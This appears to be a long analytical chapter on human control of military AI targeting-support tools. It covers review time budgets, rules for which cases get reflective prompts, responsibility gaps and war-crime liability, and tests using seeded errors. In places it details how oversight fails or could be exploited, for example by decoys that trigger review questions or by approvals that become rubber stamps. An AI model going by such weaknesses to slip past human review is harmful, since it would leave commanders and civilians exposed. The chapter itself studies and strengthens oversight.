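*Advancing ethics support in military organizations* (2025) evaluates a value-based reflection tool from the same Dutch career course. It draws on five interviews, notes from 45 meetings with trainers and evaluation notes from 755 participants. The study calls the tool a promising way to build moral competence through reflection, empathy and psychological safety. These data are good evidence that soldiers will take part in such discussions, but they do not measure whether soldiers decide better under pressure.

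A reflection machine is available on every night shift, and career concerns don't affect its questions. But officers can ignore it even more easily than they can ignore a colleague, so Gerber's requirement of a written reason applies to it too.

### Who sets the clock

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent when the situation itself leaves little time, as in nuclear early warning, where a missile usually hits less than 30 minutes after launch. It is induced when superiors make people keep up with the machine, as they reportedly did in Gaza.

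Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster detection by AI early-warning systems will give leaders more time to think, as supporters hope, because someone has to check the warning. High accuracy in tests does not show that a particular alarm is real. Such systems can also make mistakes that a person would not, and their reasoning is often opaque. For example, if AI cut detection from six minutes to two but confirming its output took five minutes longer, leaders would have one minute less to decide.

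Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles.

Checking does not always use up the time saved, since one team can consult a separate radar while another gathers the leaders. The deadline also depends partly on policy. A state needs to decide before impact only if it plans to launch before impact, and a state whose submarines would survive an attack can wait.

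The strongest reply is that delay also leads to deaths and lost battles. While a brigade spends ten minutes watching a launcher, the launcher may fire on a town. Boyd thought that speed, disruption or deception could make an opponent's decision cycle collapse. But a staff that acts on the first picture it receives is also easier to deceive. How much a minute's delay matters depends on what the enemy can do in that minute, which is a great deal with a launcher about to fire and very little with a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow.

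Induced scarcity is easier to fix, since a superior can order a lower daily target. Pressure from an enemy that uses AI to act faster is harder to relieve, because the commander does not control the enemy's pace. Amoroso and colleagues note that the fear of falling behind already influences the doctrine of leading powers. A headquarters should therefore record who set each deadline and what would happen if it were missed.

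### A time budget

The figures in this example are invented. Five reviewers each work 480 minutes a day, for a total of 2,400 minutes. An ordinary review takes 12 minutes, and a set of questions adds six.

| Arrangement | Average minutes per case | Cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 12 | 200 |
| Questions on every case | 18 | 133 |
| Questions on 15% of cases | 12.9 | 186 |

Questioning every case reduces the number of reviews by a third, while questioning 15% reduces it by 7%.

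Now suppose the software recommends 300 targets a day. With questions on 15% of cases, the backlog grows by 114 recommendations a day and reaches about 800 after a week, much of it out of date. The reviewers could review all 300 each day by spending eight minutes on each case, but they would have to drop the questions and cut the ordinary review by a third. At the 20 seconds per target reported from Gaza, the same five people could approve 7,200 a day.

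The software therefore must not pass on recommendations faster than staff can review them. If the commander wants 12 minutes per case and questions on 15% of cases, the limit is 186 recommendations a day. The headquarters needs nine reviewers to handle 300. Faster software without more reviewers only makes the queue longer or the reviews shorter.

The cap should also apply by the hour, because five reviewers can complete only about 23 cases an hour. If 40 arrive at once, 17 have to wait. The daily figure of 186 is also optimistic. If a third of the questioned cases need another 20 minutes of checking, capacity falls to 173. If breaks, calls and handovers also take a fifth of the shift, it falls to 138.

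### Which cases to question

At 186 cases a day, 28 get questions. Suppose that 5% of the recommendations are wrong, or about nine. Choosing the 28 at random would include one or two of them, while rules that picked out wrong recommendations at four times that rate would include five or six. A headquarters could start with these rules:

1. Question every case that crosses a set threshold of harm or escalation, such as a strike near homes. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose mandatory human checkpoints at escalation thresholds.
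2. Question cases that depend on a single source, old data or conditions in which nobody has tested the tool.
3. Question cases where the officer's own written view differs from the recommendation.
4. Add a random sample of the rest, to find out what the other rules miss.
5. Never exempt a case only because the tool is confident, since it may be confidently wrong.

On some days these rules will select more than 15% of cases. If they select 40%, capacity falls to 167, and the headquarters should accept fewer recommendations that day instead of relaxing the rules.

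The commander also has to decide beforehand what happens when time runs out. If the force can postpone a strike, it should do so until the question is answered. If a launcher is about to fire, the officer may act without an answer, within limits the commander has already set, provided she still meets her legal duties. She records that she skipped the question, and a colleague asks it afterwards. A rising number of skipped questions suggests that the pace is too high. In nuclear warning, an expired deadline must never count as confirmation of an attack.

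### How it goes wrong

Officers may learn to give stock answers, such as "Alternatives considered", which fill a text box without providing any information about the launcher. Gerber cites a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society, which found that organisations often adopt red teaming "for optics". Van Baarle and colleagues likewise warn against treating their three columns as a form to fill in rather than a support for discussion. It would be better to ask officers for a fact specific to the case and have someone senior read a sample of the answers.

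Designers may add too many prompts because each one seems to take little time. In the time budget, adding one minute to every case uses slightly more capacity than adding six minutes to 15% of cases.

Questions can also steer a decision through when they appear, as well as through their wording. If the prompt appears only when an officer approves a strike, refusing becomes the quicker way through the queue, and the reverse is true if it appears only when she refuses. The selection rules should therefore cover both approvals and refusals.

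An enemy may exploit the delay by placing decoys near houses to trigger questions. If this raised the share of cases questioned from 15% to 60%, the five reviewers could handle only 154 cases. Keeping the rules that trigger questions secret and holding some reviewers in reserve would help. Dropping the questions would save less time than it seems to, because the duty to check for civilians would remain.

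### Fixing intent earlier

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Annett and Giordano of the US National Defense University propose building human choices into the software before an operation starts, by translating the commander's intent into constraints and weightings that guide the system throughout. They argue that a human who only approves the final strike comes in too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, but that requiring approval for every step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

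Annett and Giordano's model borrows the idea of a frequency spectrum. Low frequencies represent slow-changing things such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(*f*), acts on the system's activity, A(*f*), to produce its governed behaviour, S(*f*). The weighting preserves the slow components and strengthens or weakens the fast ones according to the mission and acceptable risk. They are also applying fuzzy logic, which allows degrees between yes and no, so that control can shift gradually between people and machines.

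The diagnosis is convincing, but the model is incomplete. The article does not explain how to turn an order such as "avoid harming the village" into numbers, and it reports no trial. It also defines S(*f*) as the system's actual behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in a caption. According to that caption, influence shifts from supervision to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic. People would then have the least influence when new facts, such as families moving in, make their earlier instructions outdated.

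*Losing the Loop*, published a month earlier, would keep humans more involved during operations, with checkpoints and decision logs as well as rules set in advance. It recommends deeper human involvement when risk is high, and more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. Nuclear warning involves both high risk and little time, and the article gives no rule for such cases.

In the brigade, encoded intent could have ranked the artillery strike last because of the houses, but new weightings alone would not have added waiting as an option.

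## Who is responsible for a decision made with machine advice

Every way of building questions into staff work adds someone whose choices affect a strike, such as the commander who states the aim, the engineer who encodes it or the officer who answers a prompt. If the strike kills the wrong people, the question of who was responsible has at least five meanings, and the answer may be a different person depending on which is meant.

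### Five senses of responsibility

| Sense | What it means | Knowledge it requires | Control it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | What the person did, or failed to do, contributed to the harm | None | None beyond the contribution itself |
| Being blameworthy | Others may fairly condemn the person | They knew of the danger or should have known | A real chance to act differently |
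| Owing an account | The person has to explain what they did and why | Their own reasons, and enough about the tool to explain its part | A role in the decision, even a faultless one |
| Criminal liability | A court may punish the person | The state of mind that the offence specifies | An act or omission that the offence covers |
| Duty to look ahead | The person must act now to prevent later harm | Awareness of the duty and of likely failures | The authority, skill and time to act |

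*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) further divides the duty to give an account into two kinds. Moral accountability is the ordinary expectation that people explain their actions when asked. Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them.

One person can be responsible in some of these senses but not others. The programmers who made the tool rank strikes by speed helped cause the brigade's strike beside the houses, but they may not be to blame if nobody told them where the army would use the tool. The commander must account for the strike even if he made no mistake.

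### How gaps open

A responsibility gap occurs when people suffer harm and nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. He argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, but people can neither predict nor control what a machine will do after it has learned from its surroundings. He concluded that society must either do without these machines or accept that nobody is responsible for their behaviour.

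Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that Matthias described only a gap in blame, and that learning is only one of its causes. Large organisations had such gaps long before AI because many people each contribute a little to an outcome, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The brigade's strike is an example, because no single person understood both the ranking and the village. A printed list of weapons sorted by time to strike could have caused the same gap.

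Other gaps concern accountability and the duty to look ahead. There is a gap in moral accountability when an officer can't explain why a vehicle scored 85%. Parliament may face a gap in public accountability if a supplier keeps the tool's workings secret. A gap in the duty to look ahead opens when people don't recognise the duty or can't fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use an AI weapon lawfully, but lack the training to do so or the capacity to resist pressure from their superiors. A headquarters can close that gap before anyone dies by changing the training or the pace.

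Some philosophers think a few gaps in blame are acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, provided the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but point out that the dispute is about whether anyone can set such standards of care for AI. Minab illustrates the difficulty, since the software's users and its supplier reportedly each thought that finding outdated intelligence was someone else's job.

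### Blaming the nearest human

People may look for someone to blame even when nobody clearly deserves it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, because the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they could do little to control.

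Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators judged it by the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but that explanation left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

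Armed forces may even benefit from having an operator to blame for decisions that the operator barely controls. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, imagines a ship's defensive gun that hits 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve. She is in the loop but can't meaningfully answer for any single shot. Simpson calls it exploitative to put her there so that the force has an individual to hold liable. An officer with 20 seconds per target has only a little more control than she does.

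Even when "human error" is a true explanation, as it may be for the Minab strike, it can be incomplete. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that human error is hard to separate from the technology, because targeting software shapes how people process intelligence and reach decisions.

### What a court must establish

Criminal law offers some protection against scapegoating because most serious offences require a guilty state of mind. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, the accused must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) explains that, read strictly, this means recklessness, or foreseeing a possible harm and going ahead anyway, is not enough. A commander who mistook a truck for a rocket launcher did not intend to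 attack civilians, even if he was careless.

Other courts have accepted a less culpable state of mind. In *Galić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes a scenario where the difference matters. A general knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before, dismisses the concerns and deploys it in a city, where it destroys a school. The general looks reckless, but under the strict reading a prosecutor would have to show that the general meant to hit civilians or knew that civilians would be hit in the ordinary course of events.

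Automation bias makes conviction harder still. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) considers whether a Patriot crew would have been criminally responsible if the aircraft they shot down in March 2003 had been civilian. The crew had about a minute and trusted the machine, so they may have lacked the state of mind that a war crime requires. An officer who trusts a tool completely therefore has a better legal defence than one who has doubts but approves the strike anyway.

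Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can also be liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control, if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent. But the rule requires a crime by a subordinate, and software is not a subordinate. If the officer who forwarded the strike made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

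*Command Responsibility* (2021) uses this doctrine as a model for the control of autonomous weapons. Commanders would have to tell their forces what they know about a weapon's limits, restrict when and where it operates, and investigate if it behaves unexpectedly. These duties would also suit advisory tools. A commander who has investigated one false match can hardly claim ignorance when a similar one occurs.

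Most careless reliance on software will fall short of a war crime, but it can still end a career. Filler points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that a US Navy captain can lose her command because of a collision that happened while she was asleep. US military law also punishes dereliction of duty through neglect. Some commentators would go further and impose strict liability, which needs no proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) reject this in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*. Strict liability for individuals could send an officer to prison for a software fault nobody had told her about.

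### What a record of questions would prove

According to *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, an attack's results rarely prove guilt by themselves, because courts judge the attack on what was known at the time. A record made before the strike is therefore valuable evidence that can help the prosecution or the defence.

Suppose a reflection machine asks who is in the houses tonight. If the officer answers "Drone checked at 02:10, nobody seen", the record supports a claim that any mistake was honest and reasonable. If she answers "Unknown" and the commander reads this and approves the strike, the record is evidence that he knew of the risk and accepted it. An answer like "Alternatives considered" proves only that someone filled in the box. The log must also show when each person read an answer, because a warning the commander never saw doesn't prove that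 he knew of the risk.

Commanders therefore have a legal reason to avoid good questions, because an answer can give them knowledge they lacked. A force can reduce that incentive by making it a disciplinary offence to ignore an available check. Under the US-led declaration of 2023, commanders should "exercise appropriate care" with military AI. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as requiring conscious decisions that take account of the system's function, the user's training and the target. Specific answers to the questions would be good evidence of that care.

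### Do reflection machines preserve responsibility?

Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues worry that overreliance on machine advice makes it unclear who is to blame when someone follows a wrong recommendation. A reflection machine should counter this by making the expert decide more deliberately and, ideally, foresee the possible consequences. They conclude that such machines offer opportunities for responsible decisions "without accountability gaps".

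The argument is that an officer who has answered a good question can give her own reasons, instead of saying that the software ranked an option first, and that she could have chosen differently because she has considered an alternative. The point about reasons fits well with the law of armed conflict, which, as Responsible Statecraft notes, assumes that an attacker can state the facts behind the belief that a target was lawful. An officer might invent her reasons after making up her mind, but a colleague can check them once she has written them down.

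Van Eerdt hoped that a reflection machine's questions would strengthen an officer's feeling of responsibility. Even if they reliably did, they would also have to give her more control. Otherwise, the machine would train her to accept blame that belongs to others.

It is risky to treat an operator's answer to a prompt as proof of control. An article in the military ethics journal Ethik und Militär examines a demonstrator for the Future Combat Air System, a European project for a network of aircraft and drones. The demonstrator is meant to offer "reflective assistance". One screen labels a vehicle as a Russian air defence system with 83% probability, marks its gun and radar in red, and offers buttons such as "Review" and "Investigate". The article argues that operators who make all the checks lose most of the software's speed advantage, while those who skip them have to trust the software.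 Even the checks may not explain how the software recognised a radar. The article concludes that real control does not seem feasible and that it is inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible.

The criticism of the screen is sound, since red boxes around a gun and a radar add no independent evidence. The general conclusion is too strong. A force can question selected cases without checking everything, and an officer doesn't need to understand a neural network to order a second look from another angle. But unless she has the time to look, a source other than the tool, and the power to wait or refuse, her answer shows little more than that she was present.

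A log can also protect the institution at the officer's expense. If it keeps only her answers, investigators will find "Unknown" beside her name and nothing about the general who demanded 300 targets a day. Filler describes how senior leaders can claim that they had too little knowledge or control, leaving those below them to be held accountable. The log should therefore record senior leaders' choices too, including who set the deadline, which options the software could not show, and who received earlier warnings. The officer should be able to enter "No time to check", and a superior should have to reply by name. She should have access to the complete log if she faces an inquiry.

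Haselager and colleagues concede that a reflection machine brings its designers into the chain of decision-making, which may create new cases where it is unclear who is to blame. Blame would be hardest to judge when the machine never asked a relevant question. An officer who sees no prompt may assume that there is nothing to check, while the designers may say that they never promised a complete list of questions. Keeping the machine simple helps because an investigator can then read the rules that trigger each question. If the force's own officers and lawyers write those rules, the people responsible for them are also subject to military discipline.

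### Advice that is better than its user can understand

Reflection machines work on the assumption that an officer can state good reasons for a good plan. Simpson describes machine advice for which the officer may be unable to give such reasons. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have chosen its 37th move in the second game about once in 10,000 times. The move baffled expert commentators but probably decided the game. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military software to show it too, for instance by sending a tank into a town where doctrine calls for infantry.

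A commander can't tell such a plan from a blunder by examining it. She can rely only on the tool's general record, so Simpson concludes that responsibility shifts to the people whose job was to test and approve the tool. A commander who uses the tool as instructed deserves neither blame for a bad result nor praise for a good one, and in some cases nobody will be blameworthy. A patient may refuse unexplained treatment for the sake of autonomy, but in Simpson's view a commander must follow advice known to achieve the objective at lower risk.

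This argument depends on a track record that war rarely provides. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a later version of the program learned by playing itself 4.9 million times. Simpson accepts that training never includes the real enemy, who will adapt. A tool's general reliability also can't establish who is asleep in a particular house or whether their deaths would be excessive. The argument is therefore more persuasive for an unusual convoy route than for a strike beside homes.

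It does reveal a weakness in reflection machines. If they make a commander defend every surprising plan by ordinary doctrine, they will discourage brilliant plans along with bad ones. It would be better for the machine to ask whether present conditions match those of the tests, and at what point the staff could still stop. Simpson notes that an unusual plan usually moves risk from some soldiers to others, so the machine should also ask who would bear that risk.

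### The people who fit the tool into the headquarters

Public debate tends to focus on developers and users. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, draw attention to the integrators between them, such as project managers, engineers, lawyers and human factors specialists. Integrators make sure that developers know how people will use a tool and that users can interpret and query its output. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but a brigade also needs people to do this work.

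One example is the group chat on the Signal messaging app in which senior US officials discussed an imminent operation in Yemen. An official's phone had stored a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion, so a journalist was added to the chat by mistake. The encryption worked and nobody hacked anything. Trained integrators would probably have noticed that the phone had no way to verify whose number it held.

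In a headquarters, an integrator should be responsible for information missing from the screen and for what users never learn about the tool. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a tool's training, testing and risks to meet their legal standard. Integrators are well placed to turn test reports into warnings that a tired officer can use, but the state has to give someone that task and the authority to delay a launch.

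### Is any of this new?

Filler argues that AI adds little to the old problem of responsibility in war. Commanders have always used weapons that have no intentions and acted on incomplete information. For Filler, trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. Human judgment under stress is opaque too, and software may leave a better record of it. Any accountability gap comes from what institutions choose or neglect to do. A commander who refuses a tool that would have spared civilians is also responsible for that choice.

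*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by considering attitudes such as anger and resentment. It argues that because it makes no sense to direct these at an AI system, such systems don't undermine the practice of holding people responsible.

These arguments show that the commander's duty remains, but it may now be harder to fulfil. A commander can telephone the scout who sent an unverified report, and may know how reliable that scout has been. But the people who understand a targeting tool may work for a company outside the chain of command, and an update can change the tool overnight. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) therefore examines how people and machines work together in practice and what follows from this.

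### One mistaken strike

In this invented example, software labels a parked truck carrying pipes as a rocket launcher, with 85% confidence. Thirty people are asleep in the houses beside it. A reflection machine prompts the reviewing officer to say what other evidence points to a launcher and who is in the houses. She has two minutes and six more cases waiting, so she writes "No second source, occupancy unknown" and forwards the case. The commander reads her answer. He could use a drone overhead to take another look, and nothing suggests that the vehicle is about to fire, but within a minute he approves a strike that kills nine people.

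Investigators find that the tool had confused pipe trucks with launchers in the developer's tests. The developer disclosed this in an annex to its test report. The integrator read the annex but added no warning to the screen or the training. The defence ministry had approved the tool after tests in open desert and had ordered five reviewers to clear 300 cases a day.

| Who | Blame | What follows |
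|---|---|---|
| Commander | Heavy. He knew what was missing and had the means, time and authority to check | Probably loses his command. A court that accepts recklessness might convict him, but one that requires intent probably would not |
| Reviewer | Little. She reported the doubt honestly and had no time to resolve it | Explains why she forwarded the case, if she had the power to hold it |
| Integrator | Substantial. It knew of the fault and of the people who would rely on the tool | Faces discipline or a contract claim, and warns every other headquarters |
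| Developer | Moderate. It disclosed the fault but supplied the tool without correcting it | Relabels the training pictures and tests the tool again |
| State | Institutional. It approved the tool on unsuitable tests and set a pace that left no time for checks | Answers for the failure to take precautions, pays compensation, lowers the quota and reports publicly |

Holding one party responsible does not make another less responsible. The integrator's failure does not excuse the commander, because he had already learned enough from the reviewer's answer to order another look. Compensation is different because it is a fixed sum, and the state may want to recover part of it from its supplier.

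Small changes in the facts would change who is to blame. If the reviewer had written "Second source confirmed" when there was none, much of the blame would shift to her. Perhaps no individual would be to blame if the vehicle had seemed about to fire, a second look had also suggested a launcher, and nobody had known of the labelling fault. The state would still owe the families an explanation and have to correct the tool.

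How responsibility is divided also depends on the log showing that the commander opened the reviewer's answer. If the log had kept only her entry, investigators would see that she forwarded a strike without knowing who was in the houses, and might not investigate anyone else.

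## Testing whether control is real

The log of one strike can show what each person knew, but not how often the same people would catch a bad recommendation. To measure that, testers have to give officers recommendations already known to be good or bad, and count how often the officers accept or reject each kind. There is no agreed way to do this yet. NATO's Science and Technology Organization ended its summary of a symposium on human control with a call to "develop robust evaluation metrics".

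### What an approval rate hides

The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect because the software can count clicks, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer catches errors. Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong. A perfect reviewer approves the 160 good ones, or 80%. A reviewer who approves 80% at random has about the same rate but lets through about 32 of the 40 errors. A rate of 99% would be alarming for this tool but about right for one that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

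Testers therefore need to insert deliberately wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, into an exercise to see whether users catch them. The officer must be able to catch each error in the time available, using evidence in the file or from a unit reached by telephone. Otherwise the result depends on luck. Some of the errors should be omissions, such as a list of options that leaves out waiting. An outside inspector should choose at least some of the errors, because a supplier would be tempted to pick easy ones.

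| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | How often a bad recommendation gets past the user | How much harm each error would have done |
| Right advice rejected | What the user's caution costs | Whether the user had a sensible reason to refuse |
| Override rate | How often users reject or change a recommendation | Whether they were right to do so |
| Time per decision | Whether there was time to check anything | What the user did with the time |
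| Reasons and alternatives | Whether the user can defend the decision and name another option | Whether those reasons came before the decision or after it |
| Self-reported engagement | How much thinking users believe they did | Whether they judge themselves accurately |

To test an officer's reasons, an examiner can hide the screen after a decision and ask for the best evidence on each side and one option that was not on the list. A fluent officer might still make up a good answer on the spot. Paired cases are harder to pass by speaking well. Testers write two versions of a strike case that differ in a single fact, such as whether thirty people are sleeping next door, and give them to different officers at random. If both groups approve the strike equally often, that fact probably had little effect on their decisions, whatever the officers say about it. This comes close to a direct test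 of the tracking condition.

### Asking users how much they thought

In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* (2025), Fischer and Schraffenberger argue that most evaluations look only at the final decision and ignore how people reached it. Brain recordings and pupil measurements can track mental effort, but they need equipment and expertise. A questionnaire is cheaper, so Fischer and Schraffenberger collected seven existing ones, mostly from education and healthcare, and adapted sample statements for people who use decision-support systems. Users would rate their agreement with statements such as "I feel in control of the decision" and "I know about the advantages and disadvantages of each option".

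Developing such a scale takes three phases: collecting statements, building and trimming the questionnaire, and checking that it measures what it should. Fischer and Schraffenberger have begun the first phase, so nobody can yet say what a good score would be. They also warn that overconfident people may report high confidence without examining the information. To balance this, they want to include other statements about reflection and alternatives.

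The scale's wording also causes difficulty for a test of control. Many of the statements begin "The DSS helped me to", because the scale is mainly meant to judge the system. An officer who caught an error by telephoning another unit, with no help from the software, would give low scores even though she was firmly in control. "I evaluated the machine recommendation" would suit a military test better, but the paper considers this wording and does not favour it. The paper also suggests that the scale could remind people to think. That would change the behaviour being measured, so testers should hand out the questionnaire only after the last case.

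For now, a force could start a debriefing with the statements and compare the scores with the errors each officer accepted. The scores may not match the errors well, since few participants in the heart-sound trial mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse.

### Scenarios from NATO and Dutch research

Boardman and McNeish report that a NATO research group turned the six conditions of human control into draft requirements for buyers of AI systems. Each draft leaves its threshold blank. A system must, for example, provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project has to replace the brackets with something measurable, and would probably test it with users in a live or simulated setting. For the brigade's strike-ranking tool, the blanks might look like this, with invented thresholds:

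| Condition | Threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | An officer can add a missing option within 30 seconds | Leave waiting off the list and see who adds it |
| Ability to affect the system | A new protected site reaches every screen within five minutes | Announce halfway through that a school has reopened |
| Time | Officers check a second source in nine cases out of ten | Keep six other cases in the queue |
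| Understanding of the situation | Officers know where nearby civilians are in nine cases out of ten | Freeze the screen and ask |
| Understanding of the system | Everyone on shift can say where the "85%" comes from | Ask them without warning |
| Ability to predict | Officers foresee four out of five of the tool's mistakes | Show new images, some in fog, before the tool labels them |

A headquarters can pass all six tests with one tool but fail when three tools use one another's outputs, so Boardman and McNeish want testers to assess human control in the wider network as well as in each system. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) calculate how errors can build up. If a program judges single images correctly 95% of the time and one item requires 30 images, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95³⁰,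 or about 79%, assuming the mistakes are independent. A target file with 30 machine-labelled images could have the same problem, so a test should cover the whole file, not just its individual labels.

The research group's final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (December 2025), includes military scenarios, one of which tests control over an armed ground robot in a tunnel. A headquarters also needs scenarios that test control over decision-support systems, where staff may accept a wrong list because it looks plausible.

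Van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, offer a method for building test scenarios. They start with a mission in an invented country, where an explosion has hit a block of flats and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. The researchers then vary the conditions. A robot may work in or out of sight, search a house, help sort the wounded, or lose its radio link. They recommend writing scenarios for what could go wrong as well as for the expected course of events.

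Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures for such tests. Experienced control is how far people feel in control, which testers can measure with questionnaires and interviews. Moral ability is whether people had the expertise, time and awareness to make the right decision. In a values evaluation, testers ask team members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate. A week after the virtual-reality exercise, the soldiers discussed in a workshop which values had been at stake. They identified a tension between speed and care, and one soldier would always have put care first.

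Asking people afterwards whether a decision was appropriate can miss options they never considered. The brigade's officer would probably have called the drone strike appropriate, because she never thought of waiting. It would be more useful to show her that option before asking, and also to ask someone who speaks for the people in the houses.

Two hypothetical cases from Stadelmann and colleagues would make good seeded errors. In one, a tool gives a site high priority because it resembles hostile sites in earlier wars, although civilians now use it for deliveries. In the other, movements change so gradually that software built to flag sudden anomalies raises no alert. The missing alert is an error of omission, which officers can catch only if they look at something besides the alerts.

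### An exercise with 40 seeded errors

In a hypothetical exercise, testers randomly assign officers to two groups. Both groups review the same 200 recommendations, including 40 that the testers deliberately made wrong, with the same files and deadlines. Only one group gets prompts from a reflection machine. The prompts appear on both good and bad recommendations so that a prompt doesn't reveal an error.

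| | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors accepted, out of 40 | 18 (45%) | 10 (25%) |
| Good recommendations rejected, out of 160 | 8 (5%) | 24 (15%) |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 174 (87%) | 166 (83%) |
| Approval rate | 85% | 73% |
| Total cost, if an accepted error costs 10 and a wrong rejection 1 | 188 | 124 |

The prompts led officers to accept eight fewer errors but reject good advice 16 more times, so their accuracy fell. However, accuracy weights a strike on a family home and a missed chance to hit an empty truck equally. If accepting an error is ten times as bad as rejecting good advice, the weighted total of mistakes is 18 × 10 + 8 = 188 without prompts and 10 × 10 + 24 = 124 with them. In this exercise, the prompts are worth having whenever accepting an error is more than twice as bad as rejecting good advice.

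The commander should set that ratio before seeing the results, and it will vary with the task. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a rescue team that must quickly decide whether a wounded person is the missing soldier they came for or part of an ambush. If the team rejects a correct identification, it leaves the soldier behind.

The result also depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the exercise, one recommendation in five was wrong. If the figure in operations were one in twenty, 1,000 recommendations would include 50 errors and 950 good recommendations. Officers who behaved as they did in the exercise would, on average, accept 22.5 errors and reject 47.5 good recommendations without prompts, and accept 12.5 errors and reject 142.5 good recommendations with them. Counting each accepted error as ten rejected good recommendations, the totals are 272.5 without prompts and 267.5 with them.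 The prompts lose almost all their advantage because there are so many more good recommendations to reject. This is a reason to use them only in the kinds of case where errors are common.

Forty errors per group are also too few. The share of errors accepted fell by 20 percentage points, and the uncertainty around that figure comes from its standard error:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 0.104

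Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives about 20 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 40. The prompts may have prevented almost none of the accepted errors, or most of them. The interval for the extra rejections is narrower, about 3 to 17 points, because each group had 160 good recommendations. The exercise therefore gives stronger evidence that the prompts increase rejections of good recommendations than that they reduce accepted errors.

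The test would need about 90 seeded errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. Even that number assumes that decisions are independent, but a careless officer will tend to miss several errors. If ten officers in each group saw four errors each, and the correlation between decisions by the same officer were 0.2, the interval would widen to about −6 to 46 points. Recruiting more officers would help more than giving the same officers more cases.

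### After an update

A tool that is accurate in tests may not stay accurate in use. Stadelmann and colleagues note that a model can become unreliable when conditions differ from those in its training data, and routine tests may not reveal this. An update can also introduce new errors without changing overall accuracy. Suppose the old and new versions of a tool each get 50 of the same 1,000 cases wrong, but have only ten of those errors in common. Officers who have learned where the old version fails now face 40 unfamiliar errors.

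Boardman and McNeish list rapid retesting whenever engineers refine or retrain a system, and stress the need for debriefings after retraining or a move to a new environment. They say that quickly reassessing human control during an operation will be challenging but necessary, and leave the method to future work. One workable rule would be to replay old cases after every update, and to repeat the test with users if the system's errors, ranking or on-screen wording have changed. A short retest can rule out only large problems. Officers who catch all 20 seeded errors could still be missing up to 14% of similar errors, at 95% confidence.

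Stadelmann and colleagues propose permanent "co-learning labs", in which teams would practise staged operations with their AI tools while cameras, radios and tracking systems recorded them. The labs are still only a proposal. Auditors would use the recordings as evidence, and engineers would use them to tune the model to each team. These uses conflict because each round of tuning produces a new version that needs its own test, and a case that engineers have used for tuning is no longer a fair test. Inspectors would therefore have to keep some cases out of the tuning. A tool tuned to one team might also work badly for the next shift.

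### Signs that control is slipping

A force should never put seeded errors into a live queue, because someone might act on one. It can instead have a second reviewer assess a random sample of real cases without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first officer's decision. If the reviewer takes 20 cases a week and 5% of recommendations are wrong, the sample will contain about one error a week, so it will take about 40 weeks to match the exercise.

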